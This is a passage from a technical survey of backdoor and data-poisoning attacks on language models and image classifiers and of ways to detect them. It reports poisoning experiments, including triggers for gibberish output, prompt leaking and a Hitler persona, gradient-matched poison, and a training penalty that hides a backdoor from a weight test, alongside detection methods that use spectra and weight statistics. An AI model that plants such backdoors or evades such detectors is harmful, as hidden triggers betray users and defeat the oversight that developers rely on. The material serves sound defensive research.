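In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested the outsider's version of the attack. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. They called an attack persistent if the finished chatbot still differed measurably from one trained without poison.

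| Payload | Needs a trigger | Result after the later training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted; up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, including any private text | Yes | Persisted; models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
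| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Persisted; consistent shift towards the planted answer |

Without the trigger, the models with the gibberish backdoor wrote text whose perplexity was indistinguishable from that of a clean model's text. This attack also persisted at a reduced poisoning rate of 0.001 percent, or a million tokens in a training set of 100 billion.

Ordinary safety training overwrote the backdoor for harmful requests, which appears to contradict *Sleeper Agents*. The trigger still had an effect, but the answers were often incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which received only about 5 percent of a full training run, may not have been capable enough to learn a rule this complex. Another possible reason is that safety training includes many refusals of harmful requests, which directly counter this payload but hardly affect the other three.

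Hu and colleagues later found that the wording of the poison strongly affects whether a backdoor lasts. Some of their poisoned documents were sample conversations, the format Zhang and colleagues had used, in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the payload. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a technical note claiming that a certain file path calls for a certain command. With file paths as the trigger, the prose version reached 92.7 percent success in the finished 4-billion-parameter agents, compared with 3.2 percent for the sample conversations.

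Hu and colleagues suggest that sample conversations teach the model a habit of replying, which later training on clean conversations easily overwrites, while the prose version teaches a supposed fact that the clean conversations don't correct. They did not test this explanation directly.

The prose version of the backdoor had a low success rate straight after pre-training, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. Clean supervised fine-tuning taught the model that format, and the success rate rose to 92.0 percent. It barely changed in later training, measuring 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning on shell tasks. A developer who tested only the pre-trained model would have underestimated the danger.

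### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Clean training can also be a deliberate defence. Huang and colleagues studied a method for defenders who don't know the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor.

In 115 experiments on one 8-billion-parameter model, planting a second backdoor as a defense erased the original about 56 percent of the time. In the other cases, the original survived, weakened, or changed so that its trigger set off the new payload. The team then removed the second backdoor in 40 runs, and the original's success rate fell below 5 percent in 35 of them. Attackers can make this defense harder by planting several backdoors at once. Planting the defender's backdoor then erased only about 36 percent of them, although removing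 it afterwards still cleared most of the rest.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one model and one test environment, and all the backdoors came from fine-tuning. The team also found traces of the old trigger in the middle layers of one treated model, even though the model now behaved normally. No one had designed these backdoors to last, either. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* describes an attack that optimises the trigger so that learning the backdoor and learning ordinary tasks change the model in similar ways, which makes later training less likely to undo the backdoor.

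When IARPA extended the TrojAI programme in 2022, it added research on methods for removing backdoors. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues still called complete removal an unsolved problem. The methods reduced the threat, but a defender could not be certain that a treated model was clean.

### Backdoors that stand in no training example

In the backdoors described so far, the poisoned data contains both the trigger and the payload. Recent experiments show that a model can also learn a backdoor by generalising from data that lacks the trigger, the payload or both.

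*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a backdoor whose payload is missing from the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset and retests it. The dataset contains 3,000 harmless examples and 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. The 90 questions all ask for the answer in an unusual format. After training, the model behaves normally until a prompt asks for that format, and then it often takes on Hitler's persona. When asked for its name in that format, it said Hitler in 31 percent of answers. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to the training examples.

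Dubiński and colleagues produced a similar effect with recipes. In one dataset, 20 percent of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. A model trained on this dataset gave no harmful answers to a set of general questions. But when someone who said they were bored mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of the answers were harmful.

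They also tried to train such behaviour away. They first fine-tuned a model on insecure code, which makes it give harmful answers to all sorts of questions, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The model then seemed almost entirely safe on standard questions. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of computer code, 0.41 percent of its answers were still harmful, about ten times the rate without that prompt. Although 0.41 percent is low, the original model gave no harmful answers.

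When training examples show bad behaviour, some developers add a prompt that gives a reason for it, so that the model doesn't adopt the behaviour in general. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models then gave harmful answers to general questions under quite different prompts, including one that described them as "maximally truth-seeking". These prompts had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code. Neither the "truth-seeking" prompt nor harmful answers to general questions had appeared in the fine-tuning data.

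Nobody chose these triggers, so they aren't full backdoors, and it isn't clear how precisely an attacker could control them. In the persona experiments, the same new prompt had no effect on some models but brought out the persona in up to 90 percent of answers from others, although the models differed only in their random seed. To find unplanned triggers, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tests many system prompts and subtracts any effect they had before fine-tuning. If a prompt raises the rate of bad answers from 2 to 12 percent in the fine-tuned model but from 1 to 3 percent in the original, the backdoor strength is 10 − 2 = 8 percentage points.

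In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) chose both the trigger and the payload, and kept both out of the training data. They wanted to help dataset owners show that somebody had trained on their text. Each trigger was a prompt of 256 random tokens, and each payload was a response of one or more random tokens.

Their method uses gradients. The gradient of a text is the list of changes to the weights that would alter the model's error on that text fastest, and training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. If two texts have gradients pointing the same way, training on one also teaches the other. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore searched for a poisoned text p that maximised

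cos(∇L(s), ∇L(p)),

where L(s) is the model's error on the secret response given the secret prompt, L(p) is its error on the poisoned text, and ∇ denotes the gradient. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The poisoned text doesn't have to contain the secret.

Researchers made the poison with one model and trained another from scratch on data that included it. For a model with 360 million parameters, poison made up 0.003 percent of the training tokens. They counted an attempt as successful if a secret token was among the model's 20 most likely predictions. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, this happens by chance about once in 2,500 tries. In the best case, the probability of getting their result by chance was around 10⁻¹⁴.

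The model had learned something about the secret, but a token among its top 20 predictions may never appear in its output, and producing a few random tokens is far simpler than taking a harmful action. The method also requires knowing the model's architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and the largest model tested had 1.4 billion parameters.

### What this means for filtering

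A developer can filter training data for suspicious documents, which works best when the poison looks strange. Zhang and colleagues expect that filters for unpredictable text might catch gibberish and that toxicity filters might catch some of the harmful conversations. They think their other two kinds of poison would pass most filters because both are ordinary English.

The documents of Hu and colleagues are even harder to filter because they are prose, with no conversation format to search for. When the trigger is a file path, there is no rare string to search for either. A filter also has to catch nearly all of the poisoned documents, because a small number can be enough to plant the backdoor.

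When a backdoor arises by generalisation, a filter may find nothing suspicious in any single document. For example, a question about a favourite composer is harmless, and only the full set of 90 answers points to Hitler. A developer would have to look for patterns across documents without knowing which pattern matters. Searching the data for a known trigger would also fail against *Winter Soldier*, but removing duplicates might weaken that attack because it inserts its poisoned samples repeatedly.

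### Demonstrations and real cases

Researchers built all of these backdoored models themselves and have published some for others to study, including the one with the deployment marker, which is a reconstruction of a *Sleeper Agents* model. These models show that the attacks can work, but they can't show how often anyone has used such attacks against a released model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* makes the same point about *Sleeper Agents*.

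Hughes and colleagues doubt that a model backdoored by simple fine-tuning would reach production, because the side effects would make it unfit for use. A more careful attack would have fewer side effects and be less likely to be discovered. Users also have nothing to report until the trigger appears, so a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that released models are clean.

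## Why a shared trigger should show up in a spectrum

Poisoned examples may look ordinary one at a time, but they all contain the trigger and teach the same response. The trigger can therefore shift the model's internal representations of these examples in one direction, which a defender who has the training data can look for. Training on them can also add a distinctive term to the weights, which a defender can look for without the data.

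### Finding poisoned images from their representations

The method of Tran and colleagues has six steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take all the images with one label, compute their representations at a late layer, and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction in which these centred representations vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one row per image.
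4. Score each image by the square of its representation's component along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every label.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the images that remain.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In each attack they took images of one class, added a small mark such as a single pixel or an X, and relabeled them as another class. The paper lists 18 attacks on its main network, each with 250 poisoned images. The method removed all 250 in nine attacks and all but one in four more. In the other five, the network had learned the backdoor less well, and it worked on fewer than 90 percent of triggered images. The trace was faintest in these attacks, and the method missed between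 7 and 57 poisoned images in each.

After retraining, the networks gave triggered images the attacker's label at most 1.5 percentage points more often than a network trained on clean data did. Their accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92 to 93 percent. A second network design gave similar results.

The method did not work on the raw pixels, where a small mark matters little compared with the other differences between pictures. A trained network amplifies the mark because the mark predicts the label so well. Adding marked cars to the "cat" images raised the largest singular value of the representations from 1,017 to 1,884, but the second largest only from 892 to 1,031.

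This procedure cleans a dataset, but the defender can't learn from it whether an attack took place. A defender who expects up to 250 poisoned images removes 375 images from every label, or 3,750 in total, and would remove just as many from a dataset with no poison.

### Harmless images that stand out

Two of the four conference reviewers of the paper by Tran and colleagues worried about classes with natural subgroups, such as a "mammals" class that contains bears, dogs and cats. If a small harmless subgroup differs enough from the rest, its members get the highest scores, and the method removes them instead of the poisoned examples.

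In the paper's one test of this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and added marked cars with that label. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. One reviewer was still concerned after reading the team's reply, because the team had not tested harmless outliers, classes with strongly separated groups, or an attacker who knows about the defence. Cats and dogs also each made up half of the merged class, so the test did not include a rare harmless group, which would look much more like poison.

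*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives a different algorithm and proves that it finds the poisoned examples if the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Without an assumption of this kind, a trigger is like any other feature that some images share.

### What the shift adds to the covariance

The covariance matrix of a set of representations describes how much they vary in each direction. Suppose a fraction ε of the images with one label contain the trigger, and the trigger shifts each of their representations by the same vector D. The average representation then moves by εD. Relative to this average, the clean representations are centred at −εD and the poisoned ones at (1 − ε)D.

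To get the covariance, one multiplies each image's deviation, written as a column, by the same deviation written as a row, and averages the results. The shift therefore contributes

(1 − ε) · ε²DDᵀ + ε · (1 − ε)²DDᵀ = ε(1 − ε)DDᵀ,

where Dᵀ is D written as a row. A column times a row has rank 1, so this term raises the variance along D by ε(1 − ε)|D|², where |D| is the length of D, and adds nothing in perpendicular directions. If D thereby becomes the direction of greatest variance, the top singular vector points roughly along it and the poisoned images get the highest scores.

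Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if |D|² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance that either group has in any direction. With ε at 5 percent, this condition requires a shift about 11 times as long as σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they did not try to find the best constant.

### Triggers in quiet directions

The top singular vector points along D only if the extra variance makes the total along D larger than the variance in any other direction. Suppose the clean images have variance 100 in another direction and 1 along D, and the poison adds 5 along D. The total along D is 6, so the top singular vector points along the direction with variance 100, and the method removes the wrong images.

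*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by "whitening" the representations, which means rescaling them so that the clean images vary equally in every direction. In the example, the clean variance becomes 1 in both directions, and the total along D stands out because it is still 6. The defender has only the mixture of clean and poisoned images, so SPECTRE estimates the clean covariance with a robust method, designed to stay accurate when a small part of the data is corrupt. It first reduces each representation from 4,096 numbers to far fewer, because 5,000 images are too few for a good estimate in 4,096 dimensions.

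With a one-pixel trigger and 250 poisoned images, the attack success rate was 89.0 percent without a defence, 88.0 percent after the method of Tran and colleagues, and 0.1 percent after SPECTRE. With 125 poisoned images, Tran and colleagues' method raised the rate from 62.7 to 83.4 percent, because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. The 250-image result conflicts with Tran and colleagues' own tests, in which their method usually worked against that number of poisoned images. The two teams used different triggers and pairs of classes, which may explain the difference.

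An attacker can also weaken the trace by using several marks. Hayase and colleagues split 500 poisoned images between two pixel positions, then showed both pixels together at test time. The attack succeeded 91.4 percent of the time against the older defense and never against SPECTRE.

SPECTRE has failed elsewhere. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it against an attack on distilled datasets, which compress a large training set into a few synthetic examples. SPECTRE separated the poison well on one image collection, but on another its accuracy never exceeded 50 percent.

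Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analysed a family of linear models and found that the most damaging trigger lies in the direction where clean data vary least. This suggests that an attacker has good reason to use low-variance directions. They also varied the trigger's strength in training while holding it fixed at test time. Attack success rose to a peak and then declined, so a stronger training trigger can help the defender. They found the same effects in experiments with a deeper image network. Their theory concerns directions in the input data, not in a network's representations, so it supports the account of Hayase and colleagues only indirectly.

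### A signal that fades as the data grow

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 250 poisoned images made up about 5 percent of their class, while 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens for the largest model trained by Souly and colleagues.

| | ε = 5% | ε = 0.00016% |
|---|---|---|
| Factor ε(1 − ε) | 0.0475 | 0.0000016 |
| Shift for which the proof guarantees detection | 11σ | 1,900σ |

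The same shift D adds about 30,000 times less variance in the second case. It would have to be about 170 times as long to add as much.

One of these percentages is a share of the images with a single label, while the other is a share of all the text. In CIFAR-10 as a whole, 250 images are only 0.5 percent. The difference between the two percentages is also part of the defender's problem, because pre-training text has no labels that would narrow the search to a small group of documents.

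Whatever the exact figures, if an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, doubling the clean data leaves the attack about as strong but halves the poison's contribution to the covariance. The extra data let a defender measure the covariance more precisely, but they do not reduce the natural variation that hides the poison. Whitening can help by keeping the noisiest directions from dominating, and a larger network might amplify the trigger more. However, the evidence for SPECTRE comes from much higher shares of poison. Even a small attack in its experiments used 31 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, or about 0.6 percent.

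### From training examples to weights

To show up in a weight matrix, the poison only has to change the weights enough to produce the backdoor. It does not have to be a large share of the training data, because the matrix has no row for each training example. The effect is easy to see in a linear image classifier, which has one weight for each pixel value. When *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) poisoned such classifiers with a trigger in the bottom right corner of the image, the weights for that corner grew.

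Deeper networks have no weights reserved for one corner of a picture, but there is a similar argument for each of their layers. Suppose a layer multiplies its input a by the matrix W to get z = Wa. Let δ be the list of numbers that says how fast the model's error on one example rises as each entry of z rises. A small increase in the weight in row i and column j changes only the i-th entry of z, by aⱼ times the increase. The error therefore rises at the rate δᵢaⱼ. Arranged in a grid, these rates form the gradient

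δaᵀ,

a column times a row, which is again a matrix of rank 1. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) gives this derivation. For a batch of examples, the gradient is the sum of one such product per example, as *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) also sets out. The simplest training rule multiplies that sum by the learning rate η and subtracts the result from W.

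Now take k poisoned examples. Each input to the layer is c + t, where c comes from the ordinary content and differs between examples, and t comes from the trigger and is the same in all of them. If the error δ is also similar, because every example teaches the same response, the poisoned examples change W by

−η(kδtᵀ + δ(c₁ + … + cₖ)ᵀ).

The trigger's part, kδtᵀ, grows in proportion to k. The ordinary parts point in different directions and partly cancel, and clean examples with similar content but different answers counteract what remains. This leaves a rank-1 change of size ηk|δ||t|.

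Suppose the layer's two outputs are the scores for "safe" and "unsafe", and the trigger appears only in the third of three inputs, so t = (0, 0, 1). Raising the "safe" score or lowering the "unsafe" score reduces the error, so δ = (−1, 1). With 100 poisoned examples and η = 0.01, the change to W has rows (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). Its only non-zero singular value is √2, or about 1.41.

The same formula explains how the backdoor can be inactive and still leave a trace in the weights. When the layer receives an input a, the new term adds a multiple of δ to the output, proportional to tᵀa, which measures how much of the trigger's direction a contains. *Steer2Edit* (2026) describes rank-1 changes the same way, though it uses them to adjust a model's behaviour deliberately. The input direction determines which inputs activate the change, and the output direction determines its effect. Without the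 trigger, tᵀa is close to zero and the output barely changes. But the term is always in the matrix, so a defender can look for it without knowing the trigger.

In practice, most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so the total change is no longer an exact sum of these products. A language model also processes many tokens at once, and each position contributes its own product. The representation of the trigger depends on the surrounding text and changes during training, and training can spread the backdoor over many layers. A realistic backdoor is therefore likely to leave several related terms, some of them small, instead of one clean term in one matrix.

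### Why the term stops growing

δ measures the remaining error, which shrinks as the model learns the backdoor. The term therefore doesn't keep growing with every poisoned example, as it would if δ stayed the same.

The forum classifier described earlier, with score c + vt, shows how quickly this happens. Each poisoned post raises the trigger's weight v by η(1 − p), where p is the probability of "safe" that the classifier gave the post. Suppose η is 0.1 and c is −3 for an abusive post, so that without the trigger the classifier gives the post a 5 percent chance of being safe.

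| Poisoned posts so far | Trigger weight v | Probability of "safe" with the trigger | v if the error had stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.5 | 61% | 4.8 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 84% | 9.5 |
| 200 | 5.7 | 93% | 19 |
| 400 | 6.5 | 97% | 38 |

The second 200 posts add only 0.8 to the trigger's weight. The weight's size depends mainly on how far the classifier has to move a post's score to change the label, and only slightly on how much poison the attacker adds beyond that point.

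Clean data doesn't appear in this calculation. If clean examples rarely involve the trigger's direction, a model trained on 260 billion tokens should need a term of roughly the same strength as one trained on 12 billion. This is the main theoretical reason to hope that a trace in the weights survives when the trace in the representations has faded. But the term can be detected only if it also stands out from everything else in the matrix.

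### When a term stands out from noise

The easiest case to analyse is a matrix of pure noise with one rank-1 term added. Suppose the matrix has m rows and n columns, and its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the matrix is large, its biggest singular value is close to

s(√m + √n),

which is known as the edge of the noise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out what happens when someone adds a term with singular value θ. Rescaled to these units, their result is that the term stands out only if θ is above

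s(mn)^(1/4).

Above that threshold, the largest singular value of the combined matrix is

√((θ² + s²m)(θ² + s²n)) / θ.

Below this threshold, the largest singular value stays at the edge of the noise, as if the term were not there. These formulas become exact as the matrix size approaches infinity.

The table applies them to a term of size 0.5 in square matrices with s = 0.01. The last column gives the squared cosine of the angle between the top singular vector and the direction of the planted term. This value is 1 if the two directions coincide and 0 if the singular vector contains no information about the term.

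| Rows and columns | Edge of the noise | Threshold | Largest singular value with the term | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| 4,000 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 0 |

In the smallest matrix, the term is visible even though its size, 0.5, is below the edge of the noise, because the noise adds to it and raises the resulting singular value to 0.70. At 2,000 rows the largest singular value exceeds the edge by less than 0.01, and at 4,000 rows the term is no longer visible. A defender who uses the top singular vector as a clue to the trigger gets a blurred version of the trigger from the smallest matrix and nothing from the largest.

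The table uses the same noise per entry, s, for every matrix size, which may be wrong because developers usually start wider layers with smaller random weights. If quadrupling the number of rows and columns halved s to 0.005, the threshold at 4,000 would be 0.32 again and the term would be as visible as before. A working backdoor might also need a larger or smaller term in a wider layer. Finding out how much signal is lost would require measuring models of different sizes.

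The noise also depends on which matrix the defender examines. In a weight difference, s is the spread of the fine-tuning changes alone and can be much smaller than in the finished weights. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 non-zero singular values, so its spectrum has no broad mass of noise with an edge. The defender instead checks whether the backdoor changes the relative sizes of those values.

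### Trained weights are not random noise

The threshold applies to a term hidden in unstructured noise, but training gives the weights a great deal of structure. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney compared the spectra of trained networks with those of random matrices and found that many large, well-trained networks have heavy-tailed spectra. Their singular values thin out gradually instead of ending at a sharp edge, and a few are far larger than the rest.

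This makes a single large value much weaker evidence of a backdoor. In the 1,000-row noise matrix, a value of 0.70 is suspicious because nothing else exceeds 0.63. If a clean matrix has singular values of 3.1, 2.2, 1.6, 1.2 and so on, one added by a backdoor at 0.70 would fall somewhere in the middle of the list. The general theorem of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi covers many other kinds of noise, but it requires the noise to have a definite edge and assumes that the term points in a random direction relative to the noise. A backdoor may instead use directions in which the network is already sensitive.

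Subtracting the base model's weights removes much of the existing structure, but some difficulty remains in detecting a backdoor because harmless fine-tuning also produces low-rank changes, which is why LoRA works. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning updates often stay within a few stable directions.

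This happens because the derivation of the rank-1 term applies to any examples that share an input direction and an error, whether or not an attacker planted them. Suppose a company fine-tunes a customer-service model on 5,000 conversations that all begin with the same instructions and end with the same polite closing. These conversations also share an input direction and an error, and they far outnumber the examples an attacker needs to plant, so they should leave a larger rank-1 term than a backdoor does.

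Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reason that backdoors often encode a simple mapping from trigger to response, which can dominate an update, so they expect backdoored adapters to have more concentrated spectra than clean ones. This is plausible if the rest of the fine-tuning is varied, but the opposite can also happen. Suppose harmless fine-tuning gives a weight difference with singular values 9, 1, 1 and 1, and a backdoor raises one of the small values to 9. The largest value's share of the sum falls from 75 to 45 percent. Theory alone therefore can't establish whether a backdoor will make a spectrum more or less concentrated, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues note that the informative direction can differ between models. A detector has to learn from reference models how backdoored and clean spectra differ.

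### Measuring a spectrum

Weight-only detectors usually reduce each matrix to a few numbers. Let the singular values, from largest to smallest, be σ₁, σ₂, …, σᵣ. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use all of the following statistics except stable rank:

- **Top singular value**, σ₁: the most that the matrix can stretch any input.
- **Frobenius norm**, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²): the overall size of the matrix, equal to the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
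- **Concentration**, σ₁/(σ₁ + … + σᵣ): the largest value's share of the sum. Some researchers use the share of the sum of squares instead, which gives a higher figure for the same matrix unless only one value is non-zero or all of them are equal.
- **Spectral entropy**, −(π₁ log π₁ + … + πᵣ log πᵣ), where πᵢ is the i-th value's share of the sum: a measure of how evenly the singular values are spread. It is zero if only one value is non-zero and highest, at log r, if all are equal.
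- **Stable rank**, (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)/σ₁²: roughly the number of directions that matter. Unlike the ordinary rank, it hardly changes when a matrix gains many tiny singular values.
- **Kurtosis**: the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. Normally distributed entries give 3, although some software subtracts 3 so that they give 0.

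The next table compares three matrices with the same Frobenius norm, using natural logarithms for the entropy.

| Singular values | Frobenius norm | Concentration | Spectral entropy | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 9, 3, 3, 1 | 10 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 1.23 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The top singular value and the Frobenius norm depend on scale. If longer training or a higher learning rate doubles every entry of a weight difference, both double, and a detector that relies on them could mistake a heavily trained clean model for a backdoored one. The other four statistics stay the same because they describe the matrix's shape rather than its scale. Three of them, concentration, entropy and stable rank, measure how unevenly the singular values are distributed, so agreement among them is not three independent pieces of evidence.

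Kurtosis provides information that the singular values do not. Suppose two rank-1 matrices each have 100 columns. In the first, the trigger affects a single input, so one column contains equal numbers of 1s and −1s and every other entry is zero. Its kurtosis is 100. In the second, the trigger affects every input equally, so the whole matrix is filled with equal numbers of 1s and −1s, and its kurtosis is 1. Both matrices have a concentration of 1, an entropy of 0 and a stable rank of 1.

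## Testing the weights of a whole model

A defender who has downloaded a complete model can examine one layer where theory predicts a backdoor's effect, or compare all the weights with those of other models. The first approach can work without reference models, but it applies only to classifiers. The second works on many kinds of model but requires dozens of reference models similar to the one being tested.

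### One class with unusually positive weights

The final layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each class. It multiplies that row by z, the list of numbers from the layer before, and adds up the products to get the class's score. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, worked out how poisoned images change these rows. When the network trains on one image, row i changes by

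η(yᵢ − pᵢ)z,

where η is the learning rate, yᵢ is 1 if the image's label is i and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability the network gave to class i. This is the rank-1 update from the previous section, written for a single row. The term in brackets is positive for the row that matches the label and negative for all the others.

In most image networks, z comes from a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. No entry of z is therefore negative, and adding a positive multiple of z to a row cannot lower any of its weights. The row for an ordinary class gets these increases only from that class's own images. The row for the attacker's target class also gets them from poisoned images of every other class, and those images lower the weights in the other rows. The target row should therefore have an unusually high average weight. If z could contain negative numbers, the increases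 and decreases within a row might cancel out.

To look for such a row, Fields and colleagues average the weights in each row and apply Dixon's Q test, an old statistical test for a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest).

The table shows two invented networks with eight classes. They are identical except that a backdoor in one has raised the last class's average by 0.022.

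| Network | Average weight of each class, in thousandths | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −21, −19, −18, −17, −16, −15, −14, −12 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| Backdoored | −21, −19, −18, −17, −16, −15, −14, 10 | 24/31 = 0.77 |

With eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90 percent confidence, according to the test's standard tables. The defender also learns which class the attacker probably chose. However, those tables assume the values for a clean network follow a normal distribution, and Reese and colleagues note that natural variation in final-layer weights differs between architectures and datasets. A defender with reference models can use them to set a better threshold.

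### How well the final-layer test works

Fields and colleagues tested 502 clean and 174 backdoored image classifiers from TrojAI. When the triggers were coloured polygons, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2 percent of the backdoored networks and flagged 3.8 percent of the clean ones. They chose this threshold after seeing the scores, so a threshold fixed in advance might do worse.

Networks with photo-filter triggers were harder to detect. Fields and colleagues write that a threshold of 0.3 missed 2 percent of these networks at a false positive rate of 9 percent, but their table gives a miss rate of 16.3 percent at that false positive rate. The paper's headline result, 98 percent detection with under 4 percent false positives, matches only the results for polygon triggers.

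Q tended to be higher when more of the training data was poisoned, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters. Poisoned images made up 2 to 50 percent of these networks' training data, so the results are weak evidence about attacks that poison a much smaller share.

The team also trained 20 clean classifiers for German road signs and 40 backdoored ones, with triggers from 2 × 2 to 12 × 12 pixels, and Q separated the two groups completely. The target class was an outlier whether it had 210 genuine training images or 2,250, and the clean networks had no notable outliers. These results suggest that the target class's high average was not simply due to the poisoned images making the class larger.

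A more sophisticated attack, TrojanNN, starts from a trained network, designs a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons, and retrains only the later layers. The target class still stood out in two face-recognition networks and two speech-recognition networks. The test failed on an age classifier because the target class's average was abnormally low before the attack raised it. In the invented example, a class that started at −38 would rise to −16 and not stand out from the others.

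Fields and colleagues then tried to defeat their own test. They added a training penalty for any gap between the target row's average weight and the average of all the weights. With a strong enough penalty, the target class no longer stood out. Accuracy on clean signs fell from 97.6 to 95.8 percent, and the attack success rate fell from 99.1 to 98.3 percent. Many weights in the target row shifted to the same small negative value. This pattern was easy to see in a plot and appeared in no other network they trained for this task.

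The attacker loses little by evading detection this way, since the trigger still works almost every time and a user with no clean version of the network might not notice the drop in accuracy. But only an attacker who controls the training can add such a penalty. The team did not test an attacker who also hides the second pattern.

Despite its scores, the test may also miss triggers that work on only some classes, because its derivation assumes a trigger that works on images from every class. If the trigger turns only stop signs into speed-limit signs, for example, the target row gets extra increases from just one other class, and its average may not stand out.

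### Training a detector on weight statistics

TrojAI's organisers gave the competing teams sets of models labelled clean or backdoored, so a team could train a second, smaller model to tell them apart. A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) built a detector of this kind that does not depend on the task. Reese and colleagues describe the method as flattening the weights into matrices, calculating statistics for each matrix, and training a classifier on those statistics.

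Flattening is necessary because many layers store their weights in grids with more than two dimensions. For example, an image network's layer with 64 output channels, 32 input channels and filters of 3 × 3 pixels has 18,432 weights, which could form a 64 × 288 matrix or a 2,048 × 9 one. The average, extremes and kurtosis are the same either way, but the first matrix has 64 singular values and the second has nine. A detector must therefore flatten every model in the same way.

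ICSI's detector calculates simple statistics such as the minimum, median and standard deviation, along with matrix norms, ranks, entropy and the largest singular values. It can calculate these for a whole layer or for each channel separately. Channel statistics give more features, but they can capture a change that the rest of the layer would hide. The classifier is usually a random forest or a gradient boosting machine. Both combine many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the statistics.

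| TrojAI round | AUC | Cross-entropy | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12: malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| 13: object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
| 14: reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| 15: question answering | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
| 16: reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
| 17: malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
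| 18: malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

Cross-entropy measures how accurate a detector's probabilities are, and lower is better. A detector that always gives a 50 percent chance of a backdoor scores about 0.69. In round 18, ICSI's detector ranked models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than always guessing 50 percent, because it was confidently wrong about some models.

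These results are good evidence that backdoors often leave a trace in the weights, but they don't show how much of that trace is in the spectrum. The detector combines singular values with many other statistics, and Reese and colleagues don't give separate scores for each type. Object detection took so long partly because the detector calculated the spectrum of many matrices.

### Linear weight classification

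Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, compared the average Frobenius norm, the overall size of a matrix, in clean and backdoored image networks from TrojAI. The two groups overlapped so much that a threshold on the norm did no better than chance, even though a backdoored model must react strongly to a small trigger and might therefore be expected to have larger weight matrices. But a random forest that used each layer's norm separately classified 64 percent of unseen models correctly, so the norms did contain some information about the backdoor.

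Huster and colleagues therefore use training data to learn which weights matter. Their detector treats every weight as a feature in a logistic regression, which multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient, adds up the products, and converts the total into a probability that the model is backdoored. Geometrically, it looks for a flat boundary between clean and backdoored models. Because it compares weights position by position, it needs a separate classifier for each architecture. If models of the same architecture have different numbers of classes, it leaves out the final layer, which Fields and colleagues examine.

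A model can have hundreds of millions of weights, so the detector prepares them first:

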